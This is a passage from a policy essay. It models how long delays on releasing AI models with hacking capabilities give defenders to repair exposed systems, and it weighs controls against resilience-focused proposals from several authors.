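An extra month of delay helps some defenders more than others, depending on how quickly they make repairs. If defenders halve the exposed share every six months, extending a six-month buffer to seven months lowers that share from 50% to 45%. If halving takes two years, the share falls only from 84% to 82%, because defenders repair so little in a month. If halving takes one month, the share falls only from 1.6% to 0.8%, because defenders have already repaired almost everything. Speeding up repair therefore makes extra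 delay more valuable where repair is slow, but less necessary where it is already fast.

The flaws that Anthropic found in open-source software allow a rough estimate of *h*. In about six weeks, maintainers fixed 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. If they kept fixing the same proportion of the remainder every six weeks, the number unfixed would halve in about six months. But Anthropic estimated that it had found many more serious flaws than it had reported. As a share of that larger total, the same number of fixes implies a halving time of about four years, so a six-month buffer would leave 92% of the flaws unfixed. Neither halving time includes the time users take to install a fix.

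### What the model leaves out

The formula lets exposure fall towards zero because it leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding. Suppose that 2% of the protected systems become exposed again every month. If repair alone would halve the exposed share every six months, that share never falls below about 15%, however long the buffer lasts. Faster repair, with a halving time of three months, lowers this minimum to about 8%.

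Attackers also look for the weakest target. Suppose 12.5% of hospitals are exposed, the best result in the table, and a gang attacks 20 at random. It can expect to get into 2.5 of them, compared with 10 if half were exposed, so the defenders have prevented most of the harm. But the gang still has a 93% chance of getting into at least one, and a gang that scans for weak hospitals first will do better. Terrorists may need only one success, and to keep their chance of that below 10% over 20 random attempts, defenders would have to reduce the exposed share to about 0.5%. That would take nearly two years even if they halved it every three months.

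One of Toner's main worries about her own proposal is that several dangerous capabilities may arrive together. If the same engineers have to deal with two new kinds of attack, each might get half of their time. If that doubles the halving time from six months to twelve, a six-month buffer leaves 71% of systems exposed to each attack instead of 50%. She also warns that a newly discovered technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would end a buffer without anyone publishing a new model.

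Finally, nobody knows in advance when a buffer will close. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats the progress of both sides as random. Selected defenders get a model privately *τ* years before its publication. They complete their protection at an average rate of *μ* per year, while sophisticated attackers obtain an equivalent model at an average rate of *λ* per year. The chance that the defenders finish before the attackers get their substitute, and before publication, is

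*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A one-year private window gives the defenders only an 11% chance of a useful head start. Even an endless window would not raise that chance, because the attackers usually get their own model first. With a one-year window, the chance would rise to 33% if the defenders worked four times as fast, or to 26% if the attackers took four times as long. The official length of a restriction is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps.

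### The case for lasting denial

Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to wanting lasting denial, since their proposed ban on publishing models as capable as expert virologists has no end date. Their best argument is that some defences are too slow for a short delay to matter. For example, an attacker who controlled enough digital thermostats could switch them on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. If defenders need four years to halve such an exposure, 92% of it remains after a six-month delay and 84% after a one-year delay, so only a much longer delay would make a real difference.

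Even so, they call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and say it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. Toner therefore slightly overstates their position in reading them as wanting to deny access indefinitely. They also expect preparation to become politically easier, because governments may be more willing to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment once AI is prominent in public debate and is making countries richer.

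The slowest defences need the longest delays, and long delays are the hardest to maintain while the cost of reproducing a capability keeps falling. A long delay might also reduce the pressure to prepare. Suppose a government extends a delay from six months to nine, but managers then work more slowly, so halving the number of exposed systems also takes nine months instead of six. Half of all systems are still exposed when the delay ends, just as they would have been after six months, and everyone has waited three more months to use the technology.

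*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) presents China's experience with Covid-19 as a warning of this kind. After the first lockdowns, China suppressed the virus, and people could travel freely inside the country for two years. But Chinese vaccines were less effective than Western mRNA vaccines, and many vulnerable old people did not get vaccinated. When the government ended its "zero Covid" policy, a devastating wave of deaths followed. This shows that a country can have a two-year buffer and still leave the people most at risk unprotected, though it does not prove that the delay caused the neglect.

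Ee and Kraprayoon support giving selected defenders early access to powerful models, but they say access alone will not prepare a hospital or a port. They want a programme like Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. It would decide which defenders need help first, turn models into tools those defenders can use, and send engineers to install them. A small version exists for hospitals. The US health research agency ARPA-H is investing more than $40 million in tools that find and fix flaws automatically, and one team is building a digital replica of a hospital's systems to test them on. In the model's terms, such work reduces *h*, while restricting an AI model only increases *B*.

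### The case for defence first, with some delay

Toner would put most of the effort into defence and use limited controls to gain time for it. This approach lets many people start without waiting for one another. A state government can help its water companies and a start-up can build a security tool even if the United States and China never reach an agreement. Their work also remains useful if a control fails. She criticises opponents of control who stop after showing that it would be oppressive and ineffective, because the danger remains.

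She admits that her approach may not be enough. If AI advances very quickly and several crises coincide, she does not "particularly like our chances". Some of the delay she accepts may also be hard to achieve, since a year or two is longer than open-weight models have recently lagged behind closed ones in hacking.

Uren goes further than Toner and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". In June 2026 he urged governments to prepare for everyone having a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk. That partly came true within six months with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests but is too big for a desktop computer. This is good evidence against relying on long delays in the spread of hacking capabilities, but weaker evidence against short delays, since defenders could have used those months.

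### The case for resilience as the main policy

Kapoor and Narayanan, in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, are more suspicious of controls than Toner. They are answering the writer Derek Thompson, who argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify "extraordinary" action by governments. They suggest three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, restricting people because of harm that officials expect rather than harm that has happened.
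- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention can be extraordinary without all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger its justification must be. The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 seems to have had all three. Officials acted on a danger they anticipated, the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers, and the government used its own export powers without published criteria. By contrast, Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls on chips a modest intervention, and think voluntary tests before release could give defenders more time.

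Their main objection to nonproliferation is that it is "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". One breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could defeat it, and would do the most damage to a society that had made no other preparations. Suppose a government expects a two-year buffer and plans to halve the share of exposed systems each year, from 100% to 25%. If a cheaper training method ends the buffer after three months, 84% will still be exposed.

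Resilience spreads protection over many places and works regardless of where an attack comes from. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that when worms began to spread across the internet, companies improved browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically, got better at installing fixes and paid people who reported flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar help for schools, hospitals and power grids.

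They also expect governments to demand more power each time models improve, unless controls have clear limits. Nobody had to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years, but new digital technologies with dangerous uses will keep appearing. They ask supporters of control whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release or stop AI researchers from moving between countries. Supporters of a one-year restriction on a single dangerous skill can answer these questions fairly easily, but supporters of lasting denial cannot.

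The criticism that controls are brittle is a good argument against relying on them alone, but not against using them alongside defence. Defence is also limited by what governments can get done, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and someone has to build warning systems and pass information quickly to thousands of organisations. They say that decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions have weakened the US government's ability to do this. Controls are appealing partly because they may require only one department to give an order to one company.

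They answer that the United States should get better at ordinary policymaking, which would also help with later technologies, though they accept that restricting access might help in the short run. The advice is sensible, but reforming a government takes years, and recent buffers in hacking have lasted months. Until the reforms work, a temporary restriction may be one of the few things a weak government can carry out in time.

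### Conditions that change the balance

The case for control is strongest where no workable defence exists. In the model, *h* is then so large that almost nothing changes during the buffer. Delay only postpones the harm, but that still saves lives and gives researchers time in which they might find a defence. Preventing anyone from building or publishing the capability is worth much greater sacrifices here. Some biological weapons may come close to this situation, although DNA screening, masks and air filters offer partial protection. Toner does not apply her argument to the danger of losing control of AI itself, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than they are.

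Where defence is possible but unfinished, a developer could time a model's release according to the progress of that defence. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) propose judging the danger of an open-weight model by its capability, who might misuse it, where they would use it, and how resilient society is. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, developed the framework together. Under it, the same model could be too dangerous to release one year and acceptable the next if society had become more resilient.

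Suppose a developer agreed to wait until no more than 25% of essential systems were exposed. If the exposed share started at 100% and halved every six months, the developer would wait a year. If it halved every three months, the wait would be six months. The developer would have a reason to pay for repairs, because faster repairs would let it release its model sooner. But slow organisations could hold up a useful model for everyone, and a competitor that had made no such promise could release its own first.

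A very short lag makes extra time both more valuable and harder to get. If the exposed share halves every six months, the first month of a buffer lowers it from 100% to 89%, while the seventh lowers it only from 50% to 45%. But a short lag usually means several developers are close behind the leader, and a government would have to restrain all of them. Defenders then have to rely on early forecasts and on measures that need no specific warning, such as offline backups.

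Control is most promising when only one supplier has the capability and a government can influence that supplier. Anthropic was in that position with Mythos Preview in April 2026, until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month. A government that wants to use such a period has to act quickly and treat it as time for repairs rather than as a lasting solution.

If the adversary is a rival state, withholding a model may delay defenders more than it delays the state. Commey points out that a state agency can steal a model, distil one or build its own, while a small hospital can do none of these. In Commey's baseline, which uses illustrative numbers, sophisticated attackers need just over a year on average to get a substitute for a restricted model, and ordinary defenders need about 17 months. After one year, the chance of having a substitute is 61% for the attackers and 50% for the defenders.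 Publication would therefore help these defenders more than sophisticated attackers, but it would help petty criminals most, because they have hardly any other way to get such a model.

Commey compares controlled access, early access for defenders, and two kinds of open release under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each policy is best in some of them. Controlled access is best in 38% of the quarter of combinations that assume the most misuse by petty criminals, but in only 2.5% of the quarter that assume the least. It is also best about twice as often when sophisticated attackers are slow to find a substitute as when they are fast. These percentages are not probabilities and change a great deal with the range of assumptions, but they show that the choice of policy depends on which attackers a government is most worried about.

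A state that already has an equivalent model gains nothing from publication, so only the effects on everyone else matter. Suppose that publishing a model would prevent 5 units of harm a year by helping defenders, bring 2 units of other benefits and add 4 units of crime, for a net gain of 3 units a year. Commey compares this gain with the one-time loss from an irreversible release, multiplied by a discount rate of 35% a year. If that loss is 6 units, it counts as 2.1 units a year, so publication is better. If publication added 5 units of crime instead of 4, the net gain would be only 2 units a year, and keeping the model private would be slightly better.
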